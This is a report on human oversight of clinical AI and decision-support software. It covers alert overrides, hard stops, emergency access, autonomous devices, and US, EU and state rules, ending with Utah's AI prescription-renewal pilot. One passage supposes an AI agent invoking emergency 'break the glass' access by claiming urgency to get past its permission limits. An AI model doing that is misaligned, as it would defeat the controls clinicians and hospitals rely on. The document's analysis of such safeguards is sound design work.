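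Real alerts differ almost as much. In an outpatient study by Nanji and colleagues, included in Poly's review, clinicians overrode 77.4 per cent of drug-allergy alerts and 78 per cent of alerts about drugs and kidney function. Reviewers judged 92 per cent of the allergy overrides appropriate, but only 12 per cent of the kidney ones. There were therefore about six inappropriate overrides per 100 allergy alerts and 69 per 100 kidney alerts. Someone who saw only the override rates on a dashboard would think the two kinds of alert had the same problem.

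Some alerts leave a clinician with no sensible response except to override them. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) describes several that appear at the wrong step or to the wrong person, including one that prompts nurses to arrange a suicide assessment. False alarms can also turn overriding into a habit, so that clinicians miss the warnings that matter, according to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026).

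To tell the two explanations apart, a hospital would need to know:

- how often the alert is wrong, from a sample of charts
- whether reviewers who don't know the outcome consider each override justified
- whether nearly everyone overrides the alert or only a few people do
- whether clinicians then did what they gave as their reason, such as monitoring the patient
- what happened to patients after accepted and overridden alerts

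The first item is fairly easy to measure. *System-Wide, Electronic Health Record–Based Medication Alerts for Appropriate Prescribing*, a pilot trial of alerts about anticoagulants, found that 16 of 243 alerts were false because of incomplete data. Reviewers' judgements are harder to interpret. The reviewers in Poly's review mostly agreed with each other, but they used shared criteria, so their agreement does not prove that the criteria were right.

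The pattern of overrides can also help show whether clinicians are considering the alerts. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) studied warnings about painkillers such as ibuprofen for patients whose genes slow the breakdown of these drugs. Clinicians overrode 882 of 2,361 alerts. They overrode 845 of the 1,412 alerts where the patient had taken such a drug before, but only 37 of the other 949. They also overrode fewer alerts for the patients with the slowest breakdown, 30 per cent compared with 39 per cent for the rest. This suggests that clinicians read the alerts and considered the patient. It doesn't show that they were right, since someone can tolerate a painkiller for years before it causes a bleed.

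A clinician who overrides an alert may not disagree with it. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025), clinicians overrode 742 of 1,243 alerts about blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. In 650 of those overrides, they answered that they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. A hospital could check whether clinicians followed through on these answers.

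These alerts follow set criteria. A learned model needs the same scrutiny, repeated after every update. Chanda and colleagues knew the correct answers, so they could tell when physicians were right to reject the dermatology assistant's advice. A hospital's log would show only that a clinician had rejected a recommendation.

### Who may lift the block

The term "hard stop" does not reliably indicate how much authority the software has. Powers and colleagues use it only for blocks that the clinician cannot lift alone, while *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina* uses it for any alert that a prescriber must answer before moving on. A hospital therefore has to ask which of four arrangements a vendor's product uses.

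| Arrangement | Main argument for it | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Advice only | A wrong alert rarely delays care | Clinicians ignore it |
| A block the clinician can lift with a reason | It makes the clinician pause and explains the decision to others | Clinicians give false or automatic reasons |
| A block only a second person can lift | Someone with other knowledge checks the order | Nobody is available |
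| A block nobody can lift | It holds even when everyone is tired or mistaken | The rare patient who needs the exception cannot get it |

Advice suits recommendations that are often wrong or rarely urgent, as most of a new AI system's probably are. Advice can still change behaviour, although the evidence is limited to a small number of studies. In Bell's review, all four studies of purely passive alerts found better prescribing.

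Asking for a reason for the override makes sense when exceptions are common and the clinician usually knows more than the software. A good reason also helps the next person. For example, a pharmacist who reads that the patient has tolerated the drug combination for a year may not need to phone the clinician. If the list of reasons includes a vague option such as "reviewed", people will choose it and the log will be of little use.

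A second person is worth the delay when the likely harm is severe, exceptions are uncommon and someone can answer quickly at any hour. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, a study of two Saudi hospitals, recommends hard stops for the most severe interaction and allergy alerts. Its first recommendation, however, is to revise the rules that trigger alerts. Some of these alerts concern drugs the patient no longer takes. Revising the rules first seems right, because a stronger block makes a bad rule more harmful.

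A block that nobody can lift needs a rule with practically no legitimate exceptions. Strom's example was prescribing isotretinoin, an acne drug that causes birth defects, to a pregnant woman. The hardware interlock on the refitted Therac-25 was another such block. The drug combination in Strom's trial would not qualify, because some patients, including some with HIV, need both drugs. Some hospitals remove an option from the ordering screen. *Economic impact of clinical decision support interventions based on electronic health records* found that this reduced laboratory tests and spending in every study of it, but the savings don't rule out that some patients needed a test that had been removed.

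A learned model is poorly suited to issuing blocks that no one can override. Clinicians can read a fixed rule and look for cases where it would be wrong before a hospital turns it on, but a model that weighs a patient's whole chart may block an order for reasons nobody anticipated. Making its blocks final could also conflict with the EU's requirement that people be able to override high-risk AI.

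### Emergencies and outages

Suppose a patient collapses at night, and the only doctor nearby doesn't have permission to open the chart. Many record systems offer emergency access, often called "break the glass". The doctor declares an emergency, gives a reason and gets temporary access. The system logs everything and alerts someone to review it later. Reviewing later suits this case because a few minutes' delay could kill the patient, while an improper look at the chart can be investigated afterwards.

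The same approach can work for a block on orders. The doctor can override the block for the first dose, and a pharmacist reviews the order before the second. But only people should be able to use emergency access. If an AI agent could invoke it by writing "urgent", every permission restriction on the agent would depend on the model's judgement of urgency. The server should therefore refuse emergency requests from the agent's account. If the agent works in a doctor's session, the server would also need proof that a person is present, with a fallback in case the doctor's token fails. Reviewers should track how often staff use emergency access, since frequent use may mean that the ordinary permissions are too narrow.

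If an AI that only drafts goes down, clinicians can write their own notes and orders until it returns, provided they still know how. But if every order has to pass an AI check, a fault in the AI could stop all prescribing, so the hospital has to decide beforehand whether orders go through or wait when the check is unavailable. For a drug interaction check, it is usually better to let orders through than to stop treatment, as long as a visible notice says that nobody has checked them and pharmacists review the riskiest. For the signature on a controlled drug, the system should hold the electronic prescription, and staff should use whatever paper or telephone procedure the law allows.

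Partial failures are harder to notice. When an alert service stops working, clinicians see no alert, just as they would if the software had found no problem. If software that moves abnormal results to the top of an inbox stops sorting, the list looks normal, but a dangerous potassium result may be near the bottom. The screen should show when the software last worked. HIPAA's Security Rule already requires American hospitals to prepare for some of this. They must have a way to obtain patient data in an emergency and a plan for critical operations during a system failure.

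### Devices that act because waiting does harm

The strongest counterexamples to a human-only rule are devices that already treat patients without human approval. An implanted defibrillator delivers a shock when it detects a heart rhythm that could kill within minutes. The patient may be unconscious, so requiring confirmation would defeat the device's purpose.

The defibrillators on the walls of stations and offices divide authority differently. On many models a bystander presses the button to deliver the shock, but the button works only if the software has found a rhythm that a shock can treat, and the bystander cannot override the software. This is reasonable, because few bystanders can read a heart rhythm and an unnecessary shock can be dangerous. Fully automatic models give a warning and then deliver the shock themselves. Hospital machines usually have a manual mode for trained staff.

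Automated insulin delivery is a more awkward case for the human-only rule, because a wrong dose of insulin can kill. A sensor under the skin estimates the patient's glucose, typically every five minutes, and an algorithm adjusts the flow from a pump. That allows up to 288 adjustments a day, many of them while the patient sleeps, so nobody could carefully approve each one. In many systems the patient still enters meals, so the software doesn't make every decision.

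Besides the harm of waiting, these devices have four things in common. The action is narrow, such as one kind of shock or a little more or less of one drug. The input is a measurement rather than a written account in a clinic note. The manufacturer can test the limits, for example by running the detection software on recorded heart rhythms whose classification experts have already agreed on. Finally, people can stop the device from acting. A magnet held over most implanted defibrillators suspends the shocks, and a patient can suspend or disconnect a pump.

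Devices that act automatically still make mistakes. A damaged wire can lead an implanted defibrillator to shock a healthy rhythm, and a sensor can read falsely low when the patient lies on it. The argument for letting these devices act is that waiting would do more harm than their errors. A clinician has also made a decision in advance by choosing the patient and approving the settings, much as a doctor signs a reflex order.

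Some actions in the medical record come closer to these conditions than others.

| Action | Narrow? | Measured input? | Testable limits? | A way to stop? | Does waiting do harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order a repeat potassium test above a set level | Yes | Yes | Yes | Until someone draws the blood | Sometimes |
| Order a drug chosen from the whole chart | No | Only partly | Hard to define | Until someone gives the dose | Sometimes |
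| File a normal result under a fixed rule | Yes | Yes, except for some exclusions | Yes | Yes, but errors are hard to notice | Rarely |
| File an AI-written note | No | No | Hard to define | Only until a colleague relies on it | Rarely |
| Send an AI-written reply | No | No | Hard to define | No | Sometimes |

The repeat potassium test meets the conditions best, and it needs no AI beyond a rule that a doctor has approved. Choosing a drug from the whole chart fails most of them, even when delay is dangerous. Software can then page the doctor on call, which shortens the wait and leaves the decision to the doctor.

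Software that files normal results passes most of the technical tests, but a day's delay in filing seldom hurts the patient. The argument for using it is that it saves clinicians time, so a practice has less reason to accept errors than a defibrillator maker does. The devices also get feedback that filing software lacks. An insulin pump, for example, receives another glucose reading five minutes later and can correct itself.

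Free-text replies fail because both the input and the action are open-ended. A clinic could instead automatically answer every message with the same approved text, saying when to expect a reply and which symptoms need emergency care. The woman with the swollen calf would get that warning at once, without a model having to determine whether she needed it.

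## Device and AI law: human review in the United States and the European Union

Under US law, whether an AI product is a medical device depends partly on what kind of data it analyses, whom it advises and whether that person can check its reasoning. Leaving the final decision to a doctor does not by itself keep the product from being a device. Some states have also passed short laws that reserve particular decisions for a licensed person. The European Union requires human oversight of many AI products that are already medical devices.

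### Four conditions for software that is not a device

In 2016 Congress excluded some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device by adding section 520(o)(1)(E) to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The maker must intend the software to meet four conditions, which the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains in turn:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from equipment that takes measurements from the body.
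2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, either about the patient or from sources such as clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It enables that professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them.

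Software that meets all four criteria generally needs no permission from the FDA, and its maker does not have to show the agency that it works. Software that fails any of them is a device, and its maker may need the FDA's clearance or approval before selling it. The document is guidance, so it explains how the agency reads the statute but is not binding by itself.

Under the condition on data, products that look alike to a doctor can be classified differently. Software that calculates a potassium level from the electrical response of a laboratory analyser is a device. Once the level is in the medical record as a number, the FDA counts it as medical information that decision-support software may use. A single glucose result is also medical information, but repeated readings from a continuous glucose monitor form a pattern, and software that analyses them is a device.

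The software may give a professional a ranked or unranked list of options if its maker does not intend the software to replace or direct the professional's judgement. Software that gives recommendations to patients or their carers is a device.

### What a clinician has to be able to review

The condition on independent review turns reviewable output, meaning an AI output shown with enough of its basis for a clinician to check it, into a legal test. The FDA recommends that the software or its labelling provide:

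- the purpose of the product, its intended users and the patients it is for
- the medical information it needs, how to obtain it and how good it has to be
- a plain-language account of the method, the data behind it and the results of validation studies
- the relevant facts about this patient, including any data that are missing, corrupted or unexpected

Manufacturers may use other approaches that achieve the same end. The most important information should come first, because clinicians are unlikely to review information they have to search for in long labelling.

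Two of the guidance's examples show how demanding this can be. One product ranks approved cancer drugs for a patient by analysing the outcomes reported in a database of clinical studies, and another ranks depression treatments in the same way. Both products only produce a list, and a doctor makes the decision. The cancer product is not a device because it gives the doctor the full study reports, a note on the strength of each study, the studies that best match the patient, and the warnings on each drug's label. The depression product is a device because it leaves out the full reports and does not identify the best-matching studies or the warnings.

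A company that builds on another firm's language model may struggle to meet this test because it may not know what data the model was trained on. The FDA says that complexity and trade secrets do not excuse a company from explaining the basis for its product's recommendations in plain language. Linking to guidelines would satisfy only part of what the agency recommends.

The condition concerns what a clinician can review, so a product can meet it even if few clinicians do the review. The guidance mentions usability testing only as something developers may need "in some cases". It also discusses automation bias, which it divides into following wrong advice and failing to act because the software gave no prompt. As with drafted replies, showing sources does little to prevent failures to act and can encourage clinicians to follow wrong advice.

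Software for urgent decisions is more likely to be regulated as a device, because a clinician who has to act at once cannot study the basis of a recommendation. Software that sounds an alarm for possible sepsis is therefore a device, however well its output is explained. The guidance covers the urgency of the decision but not the reviewer's workload. A doctor with sixty unanswered, non-urgent messages may have as little time for each as a doctor in an emergency.

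### What the January 2026 guidance changed

The FDA issued its revised guidance on clinical decision support software on 6 January 2026, replacing the 2022 version, and reissued it on 29 January with a minor correction. Commissioner Marty Makary presented it as a way to cut unnecessary regulation. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) finds that it keeps many existing policies and is not a fundamental deregulatory shift.

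The main change concerns software that gives a single answer. According to FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026), the 2022 version clearly treated a product as a device if it gave one selected output instead of a list. The new version drops that sentence, but a specific output or directive still fails the condition on recommendations. However, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the product meets every other condition, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device requirements. FDA Law Blog calls the change significant but a bit confusing.

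A product covered by this allowance is still legally a device, and the agency could withdraw the allowance without asking Congress. One example is software that recommends a particular antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. If it also analysed laboratory spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection, it would remain under full oversight. Several other examples involve output that a professional should review, revise and finalise, but none describes how the software should ensure this.

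The new version also changes where urgency counts. Under the 2022 guidance, according to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Issues Final Guidance on Clinical Decision Support Software*, time pressure and the level of automation helped determine whether software supported a professional's judgement or was more likely to replace it. Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, a presentation by two FDA officials, explain that time pressure no longer counts in that decision but still counts in deciding whether a clinician can review the basis for the software's recommendation. Urgent software therefore cannot use the allowance for single answers. A tool that estimates a patient's future risk of cardiovascular events can use it, but a tool that predicts an event in the next 24 hours remains under FDA oversight.

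### Three products that propose a potassium test

Suppose that three vendors sell tools that respond to Monday's slightly raised potassium result by proposing a repeat test on Wednesday.

The first tool shows the doctor Monday's potassium value, the drug that may have raised it, and the relevant passage of a guideline, with the guideline's date. It also shows that the record contains no recent kidney test, and offers a choice between repeating the potassium test and reviewing the drug. Its labelling describes how the vendor developed and validated it. The doctor chooses an option and signs the order.

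The second tool shows one line, "Repeat potassium on Wednesday", and a button that prepares the order. The doctor still has to sign it, and the server blocks the tool from activating any order. The third tool places the order itself and records its reasons in the log.

| Condition | Suggests with sources | Suggests without sources | Places the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses no images or signals | Met | Met | Met |
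| Displays or analyses medical information | Met | Met | Doubtful, because it also acts |
| Gives recommendations to a professional | Met | Met only if a single suggestion is acceptable | Not met |
| Lets the professional review the basis | Met | Not met | Not met |
| Probable result | Not a device | Device | Device |

Blocking the second tool from acting is not enough. Even if its permission restriction were the strongest of the three, the doctor would have nothing to check except the suggestion. The FDA describes a similar product that reads a patient's record, including the latest mammography report, and lists follow-up options for a professional to consider. The product is a device even though the decision is not urgent and the vendor has trained the algorithm on 100,000 cases. This is because it does not adequately disclose which information it uses or which variables influenced the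 list, and it gives too little detail about its development and validation data for a doctor to judge whether the results apply to other patients.

If the first tool offered only the repeat test, its status would depend on whether that was the only clinically appropriate option, and a doctor who would rather stop the drug might disagree that it was. The tool's status could also change with the potassium result. A dangerously high level needs immediate action, so a tool intended for such cases would probably fail the condition on review.

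The guidance contains no example of software that places an order by itself, so the result for the third tool is an inference. The inference is fairly safe because no professional receives a recommendation before the order takes effect, and reasons recorded in a log come too late to support a decision. The result is less clear for a reflex order, because the doctor has already decided when a second test should follow.

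None of the four conditions covers what stops the software from acting. The first tool could qualify for the exclusion even if its only barrier were a hidden button. Learning that a product is not a device therefore tells a hospital something about what the vendor intends to show the doctor, but the hospital cannot infer that the server would reject an unsigned order.

A human sender makes more difference for replies to patients. When an AI drafts an answer to the woman with the swollen calf for a clinician to send, the clinician receives the advice, and the exclusion may apply if the software meets the other conditions. If the software sends the answer itself, it is advising a patient, which makes it a device. California's disclaimer law does not change that. The FDA does, however, choose not to enforce its device requirements against some patient software.

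### The federal rule on information about decision support

Another federal rule required many vendors to disclose much of the information a clinician would need to review an algorithm. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, runs a voluntary certification programme for medical-record systems. Vendors have good reason to take part because, according to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026), providers need certified technology to participate in a Medicare programme that affects their payments.

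A rule finalised in December 2023 required a certified system to offer background information, known as source attributes or a "model card", for the predictive tools its developer supplied with it. This information included a tool's purpose, its input data, its validation and the uses its developer warned against. Healthcare Finance News' *HHS finalizes interoperability, algorithm transparency final rule* reports that the government wanted clinicians to have a consistent minimum of information to judge an algorithm's fairness, validity and safety. Developers also had to manage the risks of their predictive tools.

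ONC has repealed these duties through *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), a rule known as HTI-5, which appeared on 28 October 2026. According to Legal 500's *ONC's HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026), the rule removes all the source-attribute requirements and the risk-management requirements for predictive tools, effective 28 December 2026. The privacy and security requirements stay in force.

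Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* reports that the agency cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility when it proposed the repeal. The objection has some force if clinicians never open the model cards, but how often they do is a poor measure of a card's value, because a hospital's safety committee could read it once on behalf of every doctor there. Commenters warned that hospitals would have to verify products themselves and negotiate for functions that certification used to guarantee. Legal 500 advises providers to review their contracts for this reason.

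The repeal does not affect the FDA's test. A vendor that wants to keep its product outside device law still has to show clinicians the basis of the product's recommendations, and much of what the FDA recommends disclosing overlaps with the old model card. A vendor whose product is already a device has less incentive to disclose this information, because adding sources cannot exclude the product from device law, although the FDA may require other information.

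In HTI-5, ONC also intends future certification requirements to favour FHIR connections that "move beyond read-only interactions", and it mentions the Model Context Protocol, which Gerlach and Fischer's read-only device gateway uses. If all certified record systems come to offer connections that allow software to write to the record, more hospitals will have to rely on permissions to stop an AI from placing orders.

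### Which clinical AI the European rules cover, and from when

European device law has no equivalent of the American exclusion for recommendations that a clinician can review. In *How to bring generative AI to oncology practice*, Truhn and Kather (2026) regard an agent that retrieves passages and drafts text for a person to sign as assistive documentation. Once it writes discrete data into the record or proposes orders that the system could execute, they think it "looks like a medical device". On that view, even the potassium tool that shows its sources would probably be a medical device.

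The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, applies its main oversight duties to AI it classes as high-risk. An AI system that is itself a medical device, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if an outside body has to assess the device before sale. The device rules require this assessment for most software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment. The Act separately lists some uses as high-risk, including the triage of emergency patients.

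These duties do not yet apply. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026) reports that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and extended the deadlines. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms that they moved to 2027 and 2028. The split between the two groups appears in an account of the provisional agreement by Tech Jacks Solutions (2026):

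| Type of high-risk AI | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in the Act, such as emergency triage | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The delay gives device makers another year, but medical devices remain in the high-risk class, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* (2026), which is based on the provisional text. Until August 2028, makers must still comply with the device regulation, including its requirement to prioritize safe design over warnings.

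The later date may not be the last change, because a European Commission proposal of December 2025 would make the device rules the primary framework for AI in medical devices. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Provisional Deal Announced*, the outcome of that proposal is expected to determine how makers deal with two overlapping sets of rules. A hospital that signs a five-year contract today therefore cannot be sure which law will set its supplier's oversight duties when they start.

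Mondaq also describes a narrower definition of "safety component", under which AI functions that only assist users or optimise performance would not automatically be high-risk. This might help a company that adds an AI feature to an existing machine, but it probably makes little difference to one whose AI is itself the medical device, because the Act covers that case separately.

Some drafting tools may never come under these duties. If an AI scribe is not a medical device because it only produces text for a clinician to sign, it will usually not be high-risk either. Its maker would then have no duty under the Act to help the clinician check the text effectively, even though the product falls outside the device rules because of that check.

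### Oversight that the maker has to build in

Article 14 of the AI Act requires the provider, meaning the company that develops the system or has it developed, to design high-risk AI so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build the safeguards into the system, specify measures for the hospital to carry out, or do both. The safeguards have to match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, they must enable the people in charge of oversight to:

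- understand what the system can and cannot do, and detect when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state

A doctor using the potassium tool would need enough information to recognise a wrong suggestion and a way to reject it. If the tool sent orders in batches, stopping it should also make clear which orders had been sent. A stop button would not make this clear if it closed the AI's window while the server kept processing the AI's requests.

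Article 14 does not generally make any action human-only. A system that places an order and lets a doctor cancel it may comply if that arrangement suits the risk. The article is stricter about certain systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match from these systems until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The legislators therefore could have required prior review for medical AI as a class, but chose not to.

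Reversing an AI's drug order does not help once a nurse has given the dose. There is a good argument that an AI that orders dangerous drugs needs a person's approval first, because the EU AI Act requires safeguards to match the risk. The Act does not say so, and technical standards, regulators or courts will have to settle whether and when such approval is required.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act is unusual in naming automation bias, but it requires only that people be enabled to remain aware of it. A provider might try to comply by adding a paragraph to the manual. It could also measure how often doctors catch wrong suggestions and redesign the screen when they miss too many. The second approach would help patients far more, but Article 14 sets no error-detection rate that would require it.

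### Logs and the hospital's part

Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must capture events that help identify risks or substantial changes to the system, track its performance after sale, and monitor its operation. The provider and the hospital must each keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law sets a different period.

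The EU AI Act does not specify what each log entry must contain for medical AI. Article 12 lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, including the identity of the people who verified the results. A hospital's AI log could therefore satisfy the Act's general wording without showing which version of an order the doctor signed or whether the doctor opened the source. Truhn and Kather make a more useful proposal, which is to label anything an AI adds to the record with the question asked, the sources and tools used, the model version and an estimate of confidence. They also want the system to log human edits.

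Six months is a short time to keep logs that may be needed to investigate a medical error. A patient may not learn for two years that a filed summary left out a suspicious finding. If the hospital has deleted the AI's log by then, it may still have the signed summary but be unable to tell whether the omission came from the AI's draft. Hospitals that keep medical records for many years would do well to keep the drafts and approvals with them.

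Article 26 covers the deployer, in this case the hospital. The hospital must use the AI according to the instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system and, if it has reason to think the system presents a risk, inform the provider and the authorities and suspend its use. If the hospital controls the input data, it must ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose.

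Authority and support are the most practical of these terms. A junior doctor who has to justify every rejected suggestion to a manager has less authority than the interface appears to give. The article does not mention time, but a hospital would struggle to show that it supports a reviewer who has to approve 120 drafts in an hour. A regulator could reasonably ask for workload records as well as training certificates.

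A hospital cannot meet its duties if the provider has not met its own. Training does not help a doctor check a suggestion if the screen omits the potassium result. Someone on the ward must also be allowed to switch the system off for a complete screen to be of any help.

### Laws that name the human

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, covers health plans and insurers that use AI or other software in deciding whether care is medically necessary. The software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may determine medical necessity, and they must consider the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's medical history and the individual circumstances.

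The law also requires the software to take account of the patient's own circumstances, not to rely solely on data about groups, and to be open to inspection by regulators. But it does not require the insurer's server to block a denial until a physician has opened the file, or the log to show what the physician read.

In 2023, before SB 1120 became law, ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had used software to help reject more than 300,000 requests for payment in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the reporting. If the figures are right, licensed doctors issued every denial but could not have considered the patients' histories. SB 1120 forbids such denials, but a regulator could prove a violation only if the insurer's records showed how the doctors had reviewed the requests.

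Illinois passed a broader restriction in August 2025, the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act. The act allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy. They may use AI for administrative work and for support such as preparing notes, and they remain responsible for what it produces. They may not let it make independent therapeutic decisions, hold therapeutic conversations with clients, detect emotions or mental states, or generate treatment plans without their review and approval. Each violation can lead to a fine of up to $10,000.

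For treatment plans, the law describes a human-only action in almost the same sense as for orders, because the software drafts the plan and a person must approve it. A therapist could comply using a product that has no write path, or one that files its plans automatically an hour after the therapist clicks "approve all". The statute distinguishes between these products only through the review it requires, which it does not define in technical terms. The ban on therapeutic conversations is easier to enforce, because an inspector can see whether a product talks to clients.

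| Rule | What the person must do | What the software must do |
|---|---|---|
| DEA rules on controlled drugs | Mark the prescription as ready and sign with two factors | Refuse to send the prescription without the signature, and keep a log |
| FDA exclusion | No particular act | Show the basis of its recommendations |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Oversee, with the power to override and stop | Make effective oversight possible |
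| SB 1120 | Decide on medical necessity after considering the case | Use individual data and be open to inspection, with no specified block |
| Illinois therapy law | Review and approve treatment plans | No technical requirement |

Only the DEA rules specify both the human act and the mechanism that enforces it. They can do so because a prescription has a fixed form and a clear moment of signing. A law that described buttons and tokens for every kind of therapy software would soon be out of date. Legislatures can leave the mechanism unspecified and still require proof that it works, for example by making the insurer or clinic show that its system rejects an unreviewed decision.

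### Whether a duty to oversee gives false comfort

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms used by public bodies. Green argues that the evidence suggests people cannot perform the oversight these policies expect of them. He also argues that the presence of a human makes a faulty algorithm look acceptable and lets vendors and agencies shift responsibility to the person overseeing it.

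Green wrote about government decisions, such as those in criminal justice, and clinicians have advantages that many officials lack. A doctor may know the patient, can order another test and often learns how the case turned out. But the primary care physicians who reviewed drafted replies still missed most of the planted errors, and these laws rely on that kind of review.

The reply to Green is that a duty to oversee can be worth having even if the average reviewer is mediocre, because it does more than catch errors. It identifies someone who must answer for the decision, gives the patient someone to question and obliges the organisation to create records that an investigator can use later. Without SB 1120, an insurer could more easily blame a denial on a program that nobody involved understood. Under the AI Act, a hospital that ignored repeated malfunctions would have to explain why it had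 not suspended the system.

However, holding people responsible is fair only if they have the means to exercise that responsibility, which the Therac-25's operators lacked. A doctor who signs the potassium order without seeing its basis is easy to blame for a mistake but badly placed to prevent it. A law that makes the doctor responsible without requiring the basis to be visible provides little oversight.

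Green's criticism applies most strongly where the law drops another protection in return for human review. The FDA exclusion replaces the agency's own check of the product with a clinician's ability to check the advice. California's rule on AI messages drops the patient disclaimer if a licensed provider reviews the message. If human review is weaker than the legislature assumed, the patient has less protection than before. SB 1120 removes no other protection, and the AI Act adds human oversight to the device rules for products that are already high-risk, so weak review under these two laws wastes effort but does not cancel another safeguard.

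Green wants an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the planned oversight works, before the public reviews and approves the algorithm's use. He does not propose removing people from decisions. For clinical AI, the usability testing that the FDA mentions would be a natural place to gather such evidence. A vendor could plant errors, as Biro and colleagues did, and report how many of them clinicians caught with the sources on the screen. Even without a new law, a hospital could ask for that figure before buying the product.

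## Utah's prescription pilots: a human approval designed to be withdrawn

Utah has temporarily lifted its restriction that only licensed people can renew prescriptions, to see what happens. Since January 2026, an AI system made by Doctronic has handled residents' requests to renew drugs that a clinician has already prescribed. A physician approves each renewal at first, and the plan is to phase out that approval step if the system performs well.

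Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 and let it suspend particular rules for a company for a limited time. Officials call this a regulatory sandbox, meant to gather data before the state changes its laws permanently.

### What the state agreed not to enforce

The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, which all parties signed on 23 and 24 October 2025 despite the word "draft" in its title. It lets Doctronic's AI authorise a pharmacist to renew a resident's verified prescription, which would normally take a licensed prescriber. Utah's Division of Professional Licensing, which disciplines health professionals, promises not to act against:

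- the AI's renewals, although no licensed person has authorised them
- departures from the state's telehealth rules, as long as the AI follows the agreed steps
- clinicians working for Doctronic whose only part in a renewal is to be its "named prescriber"

The promise about the named prescriber is unusual because a prescription normally carries the name of the person who decided to issue it. Under this agreement, a doctor can be named as the prescriber of a renewal that only software has considered. The division will not discipline that doctor for relying on the AI, as long as the doctor does not deal directly with the patient or another health care provider. Read literally, the clause protects a doctor who never looks at the case, but perhaps not one who phones the patient to check something. Physicians who review renewals before they go out do more than supply a name, so the clause probably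 matters most after that review ends.

The promises apply only to this service and only while Doctronic keeps to the agreement, which either the company or the office can end at any time. Federal law, including the rules on medical devices, still applies, but the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

### From the pill bottle to the pharmacy

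Suppose a man in Utah takes spironolactone for heart failure and has no refills left. He opens an account with Doctronic, proves his identity through an outside service and photographs his pill bottle. The AI reads the label and checks that the name matches his. It then looks him up in Surescripts, a network with records of filled prescriptions. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, a clinician licensed in Utah takes over.

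Otherwise the AI asks him why he takes the drug and whether it is working. It also asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent changes in his health and whether he has had the blood tests the drug requires. If his answers fit the clinical guidelines, the AI renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. If they don't, or if the case is complicated, the AI passes him to a physician. He can ask for a physician at any point. The pharmacist can see that an AI produced the renewal and can send it back to a Doctronic physician.

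During the first phase, a physician reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. The agreement requires this review but specifies no mechanism for blocking an unreviewed renewal. Doctronic intends the same system to send renewals directly later, so a check in the company's own software probably enforces the review, and the company could switch it off. Under the American rules for controlled drugs, by contrast, the prescriber must authenticate each prescription.

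The AI may renew only the 192 drugs on a fixed list, most of them for long-term conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes, asthma and depression. It may not start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. Doctronic also left injectable drugs off the list. The list follows the principle of fail-safe defaults, but the drugs on it range from vitamin E to apixaban, which prevents blood clots and can cause serious bleeding.

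After members of Utah's pharmacy and medical boards raised concerns about the list of drugs, the state proposed in May 2026 to remove flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reports that the state had dropped two drugs by November.

### What a pharmacy record leaves out

Surescripts could show that the man had collected his spironolactone on time, but it would not show last week's blood test. Spironolactone can raise potassium to a dangerous level, and the AI would learn of a high potassium result only if he knew about it and mentioned it.

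The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), dated 6 May, considers whether Doctronic should have to obtain each patient's medical record. It lists information missing from the pharmacy data, including laboratory results, blood pressure readings, diagnoses patients may not mention, and notes from a recent visit at which a doctor stopped the drug.

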